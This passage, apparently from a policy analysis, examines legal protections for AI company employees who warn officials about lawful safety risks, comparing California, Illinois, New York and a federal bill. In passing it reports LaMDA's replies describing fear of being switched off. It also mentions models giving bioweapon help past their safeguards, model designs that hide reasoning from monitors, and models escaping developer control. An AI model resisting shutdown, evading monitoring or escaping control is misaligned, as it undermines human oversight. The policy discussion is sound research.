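Earlier evidence comes mainly from interviews and anonymous comments. In AIWI's campaign post *Call on AI Companies* (2025), one insider says they know little about the company's whistleblowing procedures and that it "feels uncomfortable to inquire about them directly". Another expects "subtle, indirect consequences" from using official channels and thinks dismissal is less likely. Wilson and colleagues quote an employee who knew of no way to report to the government and believed that doing so would breach a confidentiality agreement.

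These comments suggest that some staff misunderstand or distrust the channels they have, but they do not show how common this is. People who talk to an organisation that supports whistleblowers are probably more worried than their colleagues, though the most frightened employees may not talk to it at all, even anonymously.

A ban on dismissal would do little to prevent subtler retaliation. Research careers depend on access to computing power and on working with the best colleagues, so a manager could badly damage a researcher's career just by giving the interesting projects to others.

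Companies could at least make their whistleblowing procedures easy to find. *Call on AI Companies* reports that five of the six companies AIWI examined had not published their whistleblowing policies in 2025, and that none of the major companies published data on how well their systems worked. OpenAI had published its policy, but only after the dispute over its exit agreements. In answers collected for the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), Anthropic said its policy was not public but it expected to share more soon. Google pointed to its public code of conduct and several internal policies.

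OpenAI later expanded its policy. In January 2026, AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) called it the most comprehensive among frontier AI companies. AIWI had earlier given the company detailed criticism of the 2024 version. The improvement makes the lack of survey results more frustrating, because staff could know the new policy well and still distrust the managers who apply it, especially if they have heard about the dismissal that same month.

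Internal channels matter because most people seem to try them first. *Call on AI Companies* reports that three-quarters of recipients of SEC whistleblower awards had first tried to raise their concerns inside the company. One employee quoted by Wilson and colleagues thought anonymous disclosure to journalists might be the most effective response to an urgent danger, but would have preferred a more direct and structured channel. An employer that wants to avoid newspaper stories therefore has a good reason to provide such a channel.

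Staff who have given up on the company also need to know whom to call in government. In September 2024, according to UntoldMag, the former OpenAI employee William Saunders told a Senate hearing that insiders needed a list of government contacts who could understand the issue and act on it. Compiling that list would take little work, but Congress would first have to make sure that the officials on it knew enough about AI to understand what staff told them.

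## How the objections apply to AI staff who disagree about risk

A government official might get calls from two employees of AI companies. One says her company skipped a week of safety tests, and the other says AI has a one in ten chance of killing everyone. Both may be sincere and well informed. The official can check the first claim against the company's records, but no record can confirm the one in ten estimate.

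### How far informed people disagree

The research project AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. It published its fourth survey in September 2026, using answers from December 2024, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The researchers' median estimate of the chance that future AI advances will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power was 10 percent, up from 5 percent in 2023, and the mean was 18.3 percent. Across three versions of the question, 51 percent of the 1,489 respondents gave at least 10 percent, and 26 percent gave at least 25 percent.

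Almost half of these researchers put the chance below 10 percent, while a quarter put it at 25 percent or more. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) notes that answers in the previous round ranged from 0 to 100 percent. The researchers also disagreed about what to do. When asked what pace of development would make them most optimistic, 34 percent chose a faster pace, 34 percent a slower one and 29 percent the current one.

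Only about a tenth of the 19,874 people AI Impacts invited to take its survey replied. The survey also probably reached too few staff at frontier AI companies, which now publish less in the places where AI Impacts looked for names. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to answer the previous round. He objected that many of the questions took an "AI-doomer" perspective, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. AI Impacts says in its *FAQ* that differently worded questions produced similar answers. That is a good reply to complaints about the wording of a question, but it doesn't address Dietterich's objection to raising the subject at all.

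An open-ended survey question gives a different impression. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a University College London survey that asked more than 4,000 AI researchers what worried them. Portfolio reports that 3 percent named existential risk as their main concern. The two results are compatible, since someone can give extinction a 10 percent chance and still worry more about disinformation.

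More recent forecasts differ just as much. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of AI experts how likely AI was to directly cause the deaths of more than a tenth of the world's population within a five-year period. Its report, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, gives the median expert's estimate of the chance of this happening by 2100 as 2 percent if AI progresses slowly and 10 percent if it progresses rapidly by 2030. Some of the panel expected smaller disasters to prompt governments to act before one that large could happen. In October 2026, the news site Cybernews asked 103 researchers whether self-improving AI could pose a major risk to humanity within five years. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 30 percent found this very plausible and 8 percent not plausible at all.

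In an earlier tournament run by the institute, AI experts put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 at 3 percent on average, while superforecasters, who have strong records of predicting world events, put it at 0.38 percent. The two groups barely converged after long debate, according to 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024). *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the experts least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned. They may be underestimating a danger they haven't studied, or the people who study it may mostly be those who already found it convincing.

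An employer who fired a researcher as a crank for putting the risk at 10 percent would be firing her for holding the median view in her field. But the wide disagreement among researchers also makes the objection about judgment harder to answer. A reasonable-belief test would protect almost any estimate, and an official could hear 10 percent from one employee and 0.1 percent from the next.

### Lemoine and Aschenbrenner

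Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, tested a chatbot system called LaMDA and came to believe that it was sentient. He took this claim to Google's executives in the spring of 2022, and they rejected it. In June he went to the *Washington Post* and published conversations in which LaMDA's replies described it as a person afraid of being switched off. Google put him on paid leave and dismissed him in July. It said that its reviewers had found no evidence for his claim and that he had persistently broken its employment and data-security policies. Lemoine said he had only shared a discussion with a co-worker.

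Others could check Lemoine's evidence, since anyone could read the conversations and Google could compare them with its logs. But the conversations didn't settle the dispute, because LaMDA had learned from so much human writing that it might well produce sentences about fear whether or not it felt anything. There was no accepted test for sentience, and giving outsiders full access to LaMDA would not have provided one.

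Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on AI safety at OpenAI until it dismissed him in April 2024. *OpenAI #8*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, discusses the account Aschenbrenner gave in a podcast interview. Aschenbrenner said he had written a memo warning that OpenAI's security was too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing its models and research secrets. After a security incident, he sent the memo to members of the board. He said the company reprimanded him for this and later told him the memo was a large part of why it had fired him instead of giving him a warning.

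OpenAI accused Aschenbrenner of leaking. He replied that he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, as The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* also reports. He said the line OpenAI called confidential was about planning for human-level AI by 2027 or 2028. An OpenAI spokeswoman told the *New York Times* in July 2024 that the concerns he raised had not led to his departure. She also disputed his description of the company's security.

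Outsiders can't tell from these accounts why OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner, but the board could have checked the memo's claims either way. It could have asked how many employees could copy the models, or paid a security firm to try to steal one. If he was wrong, these checks would probably have shown it within a few weeks. He also took his warning to the company's own directors, which is what defenders of employer discretion usually want. They have a better case against the brainstorming document, which went to outsiders.

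### Facts and forecasts

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that the leading AI companies were gambling with humanity's future. Evan Hubinger, who works on safety there, agreed that the danger was real and put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade at more than 10 percent, according to the *Los Angeles Times* article "Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?" (2026).

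Even waiting ten years would do little to test an estimate like Hubinger's. Suppose an official thinks the true chance of extinction over the decade is equally likely to be 10 percent or 1 percent. If extinction happens, nobody will be left to learn from it. If the decade passes safely, the official should lower the probability that 10 percent was right only from 50 to about 48 percent, because a safe decade was likely under either estimate.

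A test result is much easier to check. Suppose the official thinks there is an even chance that a tester has reported a result correctly, and orders a repeat test that is right nine times in ten. If the repeat gives the same result, the official can be 90 percent confident that the tester was right. It no longer matters much whether she is an anxious person or has a grudge against her manager.

The objection applies much more strongly to forecasts, because most of the evidence is the worker's own judgment. The official also learns less from them, since outsiders can make forecasts too, and AI Impacts has collected well over a thousand. If an employee is more worried than outsiders because of something she has seen at work, the official mainly needs to know what she saw.

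Some warnings that sound like forecasts also contain facts that others can check. Coxon claimed that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and others can ask those people whether they do. The nonprofit Palisade Research has since published interviews with 12 current and former staff of leading AI companies. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at about 50 percent, and Google DeepMind's Neel Nanda at 10 percent or more. The interviews support Coxon's claim about what some of his colleagues believe, but they don't establish that the belief is correct.

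The AI tester warns that the model gave certain answers, that those answers would help someone make a biological weapon, and that someone will probably use them. Officials could check the first claim by rerunning the test and ask biologists about the second. The third is a forecast they could make themselves. If the tester states these claims separately, she can be wrong about the third and still have told the officials something useful.

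Facts can also mislead if a worker reports one frightening test result and leaves out five reassuring ones, but an official can ask the company for all the results.

Calling something dangerous is a prediction, so the law can't protect only statements of fact. *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025), which comments on a California draft report, notes that existing laws on lawful dangers consider how serious and how likely the risk is. Judging likelihood requires a forecast, so the law has to allow predictions when the employee can point to evidence for them.

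Employees can report many AI hazards without predicting a catastrophe. Gantt, writing for the labour-law blog OnLabor, imagines an employee who had disclosed early on that some AI models can encourage emotional attachment and contribute to psychotic episodes. She could have brought complaints and conversation records, which officials could have examined whatever they thought about human extinction.

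### More than 1,100 signatures

On July 28, 2026, staff at frontier AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories at launch (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026). A copy of the list saved that day shows that 267 of them signed anonymously (GitHub user akrolsmir, *Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). By the next day, the total had passed 1,200 (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026).

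The letter warns of a real risk that AI development could accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". It calls on the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately pace automated AI research. Mowshowitz reprints the text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, along with statements of support from Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed the letter.

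The charge of idiosyncrasy is considerably weaker when senior people at the company share the employee's worry. Grace Pierce ended up as the only member of her team who objected to the saccharin formula, whereas an OpenAI researcher who worries about losing control of AI can point out that the company's chief scientist has signed a letter about it. OpenAI may still think the researcher is wrong, but it can hardly call the worry eccentric.

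Still, the signatories agreed on less than the headlines might suggest. In the letter, they gave no probability of disaster and didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. Dean Ball of OpenAI signed while saying he didn't know whether or when a slowdown would be necessary, but his colleague Leo Gao wrote of a "deadly race" and said that companies must coordinate to slow down. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, complained that "emerging risks" could mean either today's security failures or the replacement of humanity. Mowshowitz agrees that the phrase is deliberately ambiguous, and thinks the ambiguity was worth it because it attracted more signatures. But it also makes the number of signatures weaker evidence about any particular danger.

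The signature count is also a poor guide to how many staff share the concern. One tally in Mowshowitz's post compared signatures on the first day with employee numbers from LinkedIn. About 9.8 percent of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google DeepMind's. People who didn't sign may have disagreed, feared for their careers or not yet seen the letter.

Those who did sign may share a selection bias. People who expect AI to become extremely powerful are more likely to want to build it, and some join these companies to make it safer. Selection can change the answers a great deal. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) found that people who came to a talk at Harvard put the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment at around 50 percent before it began, ten times the median among AI researchers in 2023. Slightly different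 question wording and advances in AI since 2023 may explain some of the gap, but the audience had also chosen to attend. Palisade concedes that its interviews have a similar problem, because it found people through its own contacts and safety staff are overrepresented.

Shared influences can make a group's average estimate much less reliable. By a standard formula, if *n* people make estimates and any two people's errors have a correlation of *r*, their average is about as reliable as the average of *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent estimates. With 1,134 people and a correlation of only 0.1, that is about ten independent estimates. Nobody knows the true correlation among AI staff, but people who read the same papers and discuss them with each other are unlikely to make independent errors.

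Money could bias them too, although it isn't obvious in which direction. Talk of extraordinary danger can make a product sound more powerful. In the Palisade interviews, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind invites viewers to be suspicious because an AI company pays her. But a real slowdown might lower the value of her colleagues' shares, so they would risk money by asking for one.

Even if every signatory were right, the letter could not show that a particular report is true. If an employee says her company skipped two of the three weeks of biological tests it had promised, Pachocki's signature has no bearing on whether it did. The letter can help show that she had sensible reasons to care about the missing tests, but the agency still has to check the test records.

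### Leaks and candour

An AI company has a stronger objection to public disclosure than most employers do. The sealant engineer could publish her toxicity results fairly safely, but if the tester published the exact wording that got round the model's safeguards, someone who wanted to make a pathogen could copy it. As with security lapses, a confidential report to officials largely avoids the problem.

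Another concern is that disclosures by staff could help rivals. In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. It suspected them of leaking details of its models' internal designs to an outside researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, according to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a *Wall Street Journal* story carried by Hindustan Times. OpenAI said they had broken clear policies on sensitive information, and that it hadn't fired them for raising safety concerns or speaking out. All three say they never shared confidential information outside the company, and Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information to reporters.

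Before they were fired, the three had worried about new designs that would let a model reason without writing down so many of its steps. Researchers read those steps to find out what a model is doing, and OpenAI's staff used them to investigate the attack on Hugging Face. A design that hides more of them could make a model more capable and harder to monitor. A rival might want to know about the same feature that a safety researcher most wants outsiders to discuss, so telling staff to report the hazard but keep the secret is not much help.

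Whether a disclosure should be protected can depend on who receives it. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, who supports protection for reports to government, wrote that disclosure to outside safety organisations probably shouldn't have legal protection. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that Bullock withheld judgment on whether OpenAI was right to fire the researchers. But Congressman Greg Casar said it looked as if OpenAI was firing whistleblowers. Bullock's distinction is sensible because a government agency doesn't compete with OpenAI. Bullock and Arnold also argue that a secure government hotline would make leaks to competitors less likely.

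However, outside experts may understand a new model design much better than an agency does. Anthropic has tried to give some of them access under agreed rules. It gives METR's staff access to its systems similar to that of its own employees, and tells employees to share information with them. It makes exceptions for certain subjects, including model architectures. That gives staff a fairly clear rule, but the exceptions cover the subject that was in dispute at OpenAI.

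Disclosure may make safety discussions at an AI company less frank, as it might at the sealant company, but leak investigations can too. OpenAI's security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones, and Balesni and Korbak say the company cited their use of disappearing messages as a reason for firing them. OpenAI says this was not the only reason.

Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. Wang worries that staff won't tell auditors what is really happening, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. Both have a grievance against OpenAI, and nobody has measured whether staff have become less willing to speak. But OpenAI hasn't publicly said which rules they broke, as Fakti.bg's *OpenAI уволни трима изследователи заради чувствителна информация* notes.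 Employees who don't know exactly what is forbidden may avoid conversations the company wouldn't have minded. If OpenAI's account is right, the company could reassure them by explaining the rule without revealing the secret.

### Loyalty to a company with a public mission

Unlike the sealant company, frontier AI companies have claimed, more or less, to exist for the benefit of humanity. OpenAI wrote in its 2018 charter that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must consider a stated public purpose as well as profit. A company that recruits people with promises like these has weak grounds for calling an employee disloyal for putting public safety first.

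But a mission this broad settles very few disagreements. OpenAI's leaders may honestly believe that releasing a model would do more good than holding it back, and an employee who disagrees has no special authority to interpret the charter. Although the mission gives her a good defence against the charge that she betrayed the company's purpose, it is a poor reason to let her decide what the company does.

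Officials are in a better position to decide. Jason Wolfe, an OpenAI employee who signed "Pacing the Frontier", says the company's stated view is that democratic processes, not individual labs, should determine the pace of AI progress. He adds that democratic decisions are impossible if policymakers lack the information to make them. An employee who confidentially gives officials a missing test result helps them make the kind of decision OpenAI says it wants them to make.

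A company's specific promises help the employee more than its mission does. In the 2024 version of its safety policy, Anthropic promised staff an anonymous way to report breaches. It also promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to discourage them from raising safety concerns in public. OpenAI has its own policy on raising concerns. Employees who use these channels are doing what their employer asked, so the company, not the employee, would be breaking faith if it punished them.

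These companies also tell staff to protect confidential information, and sometimes an employee can't obey both instructions. Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reports that the 2024 "Right to Warn" letter asked companies not to retaliate against staff who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed. A company could reasonably hesitate to agree, because the employee might be the one who decides that the other processes have failed. It has much less reason to refuse to promise not to retaliate against staff who make confidential reports to officials.

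An employer might say that people who can't accept its decisions should leave. Saunders (2024) told the Senate that he resigned from OpenAI because he had lost faith that AI companies would make responsible decisions on their own. Nanda has stayed at Google DeepMind because he believes his work there reduces the danger. Resigning is honourable, and it largely removes the charge of disloyalty. But someone who resigns stops seeing new test results, so within a few months she may have no new facts to report, though she can still make forecasts.

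## How current laws and bills treat AI warnings without a breach of law

Depending on the state, an AI company could legally fire the tester for making a confidential report to officials. The result also depends on her job, the kind of danger she reports, how good her reasons are and whom she tells. The most relevant measures are California's general whistleblower statute and its 2025 AI safety law, the general whistleblower statutes of Illinois and New York, and a federal bill.

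### What each law protects

California Labor Code section 1102.5 leaves lawful hazards to the employer's discretion. To be protected, an employee needs "reasonable cause to believe" that her information discloses a violation of a statute, rule or regulation (Counsel Stack, *Cal. Labor Code § 1102.5*, 2026). The section covers employees in every industry but not contractors.

California's AI safety law, SB 53, lets some employees report a hazard that breaks no law. It took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Worker protection regulation in Act on frontier artificial intelligence models*. The enacted text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), protects "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety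 that results from a catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or escape the control of its developer or user. An earlier draft set the threshold at 100 people, and some commentary still gives that figure.

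The act applies only to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. In January 2026, LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* listed only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known to meet that threshold. More companies probably meet it now, but an employee outside the training team may not know whether hers does.

SB 53 also makes more conduct illegal. Companies above the computing threshold with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework and follow it. A company that skips a test it promised in its framework breaks California law, and section 1102.5 then protects any employee who reports the missing test, whatever her job. But the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written shortly before the bill passed, notes that the act sets no particular standards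 for what companies must disclose.

Illinois and New York protect warnings about lawful hazards in every industry. According to LawAI, an employee in Illinois needs only a "good faith belief" that her employer's activity poses a "substantial and specific danger to employees, public health, or safety". An honest but unreasonable belief might therefore be enough. New York's Labor Law section 740 requires a reasonable belief, but it also covers individual contractors. New York has since passed its own AI safety act, but the San Francisco Public Press reports that the state will rely on section 740 to protect AI staff.

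A New York worker must usually try to tell her supervisor before going to a public body. She can skip that step if, for example, the danger is imminent and serious, or she reasonably believes that her supervisor already knows about the problem and won't correct it. The second exception would help the tester, whose company knew the results when it released the model.

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S. 1792) would protect current and former employees and contractors who report violations of federal law connected with AI. It would also protect them if they report a company's failure "to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger to national security, public health or public safety. A separate provision would cover reports of security lapses that might let someone steal the most advanced AI technology.

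| | Who qualifies | What they may report | Belief they need | Who may receive the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California section 1102.5 | Employees in any industry | Violations of law | Reasonable cause | Government agencies; supervisors; colleagues who can investigate or correct the problem |
| California SB 53 | Employees of frontier developers who work on the risk of critical safety incidents | Specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk; violations of SB 53's safety rules | Reasonable cause | California's attorney general; federal authorities; supervisors; other covered employees who can investigate or correct the problem |
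| Illinois | Employees in any industry | Substantial and specific danger to employees, public health or safety; violations of law | Good faith | Government agencies; supervisors, officers and directors |
| New York | Employees and individual contractors in any industry | Substantial and specific danger to public health or safety; violations of law | Reasonable belief | Supervisors; public bodies, usually after the employer |
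| Federal bill | Employees and contractors, current or former | Failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger from AI; security lapses; violations of federal law connected with AI | Reasonable belief | Regulators; law enforcement; members of Congress; supervisors; colleagues who can act on the problem |

None of the five protects a report to the press. SB 53 forbids contracts that prevent the disclosures it protects, and the federal bill would stop employers from using a contract to waive its protections.

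### What makes a danger substantial and specific

Illinois, New York and the federal bill all use the phrase "substantial and specific danger", and SB 53 reverses the adjectives. The phrase also appears in the law that protects federal civil servants, so courts have some experience interpreting it. In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2010), the head of the United States Park Police had warned that staff shortages were making parks and roads less safe. The appeals court considered how likely the harm was, how soon it might happen and how serious it would be. State courts need not follow that decision, but it suggests how a judge might read the phrase.

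Trade groups that asked California to amend SB 53 thought such terms too subjective. In a letter reprinted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association argued that existing laws are "intentionally tied to actions that are illegal" to give employers a clear line. The groups added that researchers try new things in new settings and may disagree a lot about what counts as a risk.

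The groups have a point. SB 53 includes numbers to reduce the uncertainty, but they measure only how bad an incident would be. An attack that would kill 10,000 people meets the size threshold even if its probability is one in a thousand, which makes the expected number of deaths ten. A near-certain incident that would kill 49 people doesn't meet it. The act sets no minimum probability for a "material" risk, so the employee still has to judge what probability is enough.

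The federal bill would also require an employee to judge her company's response. She would need to reasonably believe both that the danger exists and that the company failed to respond appropriately. A company that had added safeguards nobody could get around would presumably have responded appropriately. The word "appropriately" therefore leaves the company some room to decide how to manage a risk, but a court could still find that it decided badly.

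### Four disclosures

The next table applies each law or bill to four reports. It assumes that a safety tester at a large frontier developer makes each report confidentially to an official named in the law or bill, that she has already met any duty to tell her employer first, and that the law or bill applies to her.

| What she reports | Section 1102.5 | SB 53 | Illinois | New York | Federal bill |
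|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A test shows that the model can help make a biological weapon | No, unless the company broke a rule | Probably | Probably | Probably | Probably |
| The model can help with conventional explosives, at a scale below SB 53's threshold | No | No | Probably | Probably | Probably |
| Too many people can copy the model's weights | Only if this breaks a rule | Yes if it breaks the company's framework, otherwise perhaps | Uncertain | Uncertain | Yes |
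| The company is moving too fast | No | No | Probably not | Probably not | Probably not |

The biological-weapon result fits SB 53 well because helping to make such a weapon is one of the three ways of causing a catastrophe that the act covers, and a pathogen could easily harm more than 50 people. The company's best reply would be that the model only repeated public information, which the act excludes if it is available in substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model of this kind. But the Assembly committee's analysis distinguishes a search engine, which finds scattered documents, from a model that combines them and guides the user through the work. If the tester's results show the model combining information and guiding the user in this way, the exclusion shouldn't apply.

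The explosives example comes from LawAI, which used it to criticise a draft of SB 53. If the model could help a bomber kill 30 people, the harm would be below the act's threshold. Lowering the threshold would not help the tester, because conventional explosives are not on the act's list of weapons and a human bomber would be directing the model. Even a bomb that could kill 300 people would therefore fall outside the act. The other three texts that protect warnings about lawful danger have no such list. LawAI says New York's law covers significant harm to even one person.

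The single-incident requirement also leaves out harm spread across many incidents. A chatbot that contributed to hundreds of separate mental-health crises might do more damage than one attack, but no single crisis would reach the threshold.

Legal protection varies most for reports of poor security around the weights. A large developer's framework must describe how it protects unreleased weights from theft or tampering, including by insiders. If the framework limits access to 20 people and 200 have it, the company has broken California law, and both section 1102.5 and SB 53 protect the tester's report. If the framework sets no such specific limit, the tester would have to show under SB 53 that the lapse creates a catastrophic risk. The act mentions a developer's "storage" of a model, so she could argue that a thief would probably use the model to build a weapon.

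In Illinois and New York she would need a similar argument, because a theft that only cost the company money would not endanger the public. Under the federal bill, she would need only a reasonable belief that the lapse "could potentially allow" someone to acquire technology comparable to the state of the art. This is the bill's most generous provision, and employers have less reason to object to it than to the others, since they also want to prevent the theft of their models.

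Almost none of these laws and bills protect an employee who reports only a general belief that the company is moving too fast. Bullock and Arnold think the federal bill probably wouldn't protect reports of highly speculative future harms. Illinois comes closest because it requires only good faith, but an honest belief must still concern a specific danger. The employee would therefore do better to report facts such as skipped tests.

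### Why California protected so few workers

Whether SB 53 protects the tester depends on her job. An engineer elsewhere in the company who came across the same biological results might not qualify. LawAI offers a broad reading, under which anyone with some responsibility for information security qualifies, because unauthorised access to the weights can be a critical safety incident. On a narrow reading, only members of the safety team who work on catastrophic risk qualify. A court may have to choose between these readings, and until it does, an employee has to guess whether she is protected before she speaks.

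Late amendments to SB 53 removed contractors, so the act doesn't protect outside red-teamers and auditors. The San Francisco Public Press, which investigated the amendments, says contractors often outnumber employees in the AI industry. It contrasts the act with federal aviation, motor vehicle and railway laws, which protect contractors and cover hazards that involve no breach of law. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the act, described its protection for warnings about lawful safety practices as the first he knew of, but those federal laws and the Illinois and New York statutes are older.

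Covered employees may report a violation of the act's safety rules before it hurts anyone. The newspaper overstates the act's limits when it says that, apart from predicted catastrophes, the act protects employees only if a safety problem has already caused injury or death. It confuses what employees may report with the definition of a critical safety incident, which determines who counts as a covered employee. A whistleblower also needs only reasonable cause to believe that the danger exists, although Tracy Rosenberg of the advocacy group Oakland Privacy told the newspaper that a whistleblower must be able to prove how much damage a risk would cause.

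The act can still leave honest employees unprotected. Large developers must give covered employees an anonymous internal channel. An employee may use it if she believes "in good faith" that there is a danger, but she is protected from retaliation only if she has reasonable cause for that belief. As LawAI points out, she could use the channel properly, be identified by the company, and then have no claim under the act if a court found her belief unreasonable. The act doesn't explicitly forbid companies from trying to find out who made a report.

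Critics also object to the penalties. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million for breaking its safety rules, but at most $10,000 for retaliating against an employee. A large developer has revenue of at least $500 million a year, so it takes in $10,000 in less than 11 minutes.

A fired employee can also sue. Under SB 53, if she shows that her report contributed to the dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have fired her anyway. She can ask the court for a quick order protecting her during the case, and can recover her lawyers' fees if she wins. These rules address the difficulty of proving retaliation much better than a larger fine would.

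Commentators disagree about what else she could win. LawAI says she would be entitled to damages, while Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* criticizes the act for lacking compensatory and punitive damages and predicts lawsuits over the point. AGORA's copy of the act doesn't list damages, but it preserves remedies under other state laws. The federal bill is much clearer, providing for reinstatement, compensation and twice the lost pay. An engineer who lost a year's salary of $250,000 would get $500,000 in back pay, plus interest.

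Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored SB 53, defended the narrower law. He told the San Francisco Public Press that if too many people have these protections, the number who might use them unfairly "goes really high". He also said his group took seriously the companies' worries about trade secrets and being dragged into public disputes. LawAI sees one advantage in the narrow rule, in that the people who work on critical incidents are often best able to judge a risk, so their reports should be better informed.

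The worry about unfair reports is reasonable, but the trade-secret argument is weaker. Safety staff know some of the company's most sensitive secrets, and SB 53 protects their outside reports only when they go to the attorney general or a federal authority. If that limit is enough to protect secrets when safety staff report, it should also be enough for a contractor who has the same test results.

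The trade groups' objection that SB 53 creates a special rule for one industry is fairly weak, because California could cover every industry, as Illinois and New York did, and still require a substantial and specific danger.

### What Congress might change

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. Legal 500 reports that in late September 2026 he tried to pass it by unanimous consent, which fails if a single senator objects. The bill was still pending in early November. Unless it becomes law before this Congress ends in January 2027, a member of Congress will have to reintroduce it.

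According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Democrats will then control both chambers. The bill's bipartisan sponsorship should help it survive the change, but Grassley, a Republican, will presumably lose the chair of the Judiciary Committee.

The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House on July 23, 2026, could also affect the state protections. It would require frontier developers to publish risk plans, report safety incidents and accept outside review. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that, according to Representative Lori Trahan's office, the bill would replace frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois with federal rules. Its Republican backer, Representative Jay Obernolte, hoped for a committee hearing in November.

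If Congress replaced SB 53's safety rules with federal duties, California staff could still be protected when reporting a broken safety promise, because section 1102.5 already covers violations of federal law. But that section would not protect a warning about a danger that the federal duties allowed. If Congress also displaced SB 53's whistleblower chapter, the tester would lose her protection for reporting the biological results unless federal law gave her new protection.

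### Who could act on the warning

Suppose the tester tells California's attorney general that a model on the market could help someone make a biological weapon, and she keeps her job. LawAI concludes that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene unless the company has broken a law. The state's Office of Emergency Services receives companies' incident reports, but it also lacks clear power to make them change their behaviour. No federal authority has established jurisdiction over such risks either.

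Her report could still lead to action if it reveals a violation. A large developer must publish a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results by the time it releases a model. If the company wrote in its summary that the biological tests were reassuring, her results could show that this was a materially false statement, and the attorney general could seek a penalty. If the company described the results accurately and its framework allowed the release, the attorney general would have no case under SB 53.

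Her report could be more useful before the release. The company usually has no duty to report a dangerous test result as a critical safety incident, because most of the act's definition requires actual harm. Large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models they use internally, but normally only every three months. When development moves fast, a tester could easily be the first to tell the state about a new result.

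The attorney general may then pass her report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or another state agency, after considering the risks to trade secrets, public safety and national security. From 2027 the attorney general must also publish an anonymized annual summary of such reports. Any resulting law would probably come long after the release.

The tester's identity is somewhat safer than some critics suggest. LawAI says SB 53's outside channels don't require confidentiality, but the act lets covered employees use the attorney general's existing hotline, and officials must keep a caller's identity confidential during their initial review, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The tester may still not know whether her identity will stay confidential after that review.

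Under the federal bill, she could also tell members of Congress, who could question the company's executives and propose legislation but could not order the company to withdraw the model. For her warning to be useful in time, legislators would need to give an agency with technical staff the power to demand the full test results and delay a release. These powers would restrict the company far more than a ban on firing her.
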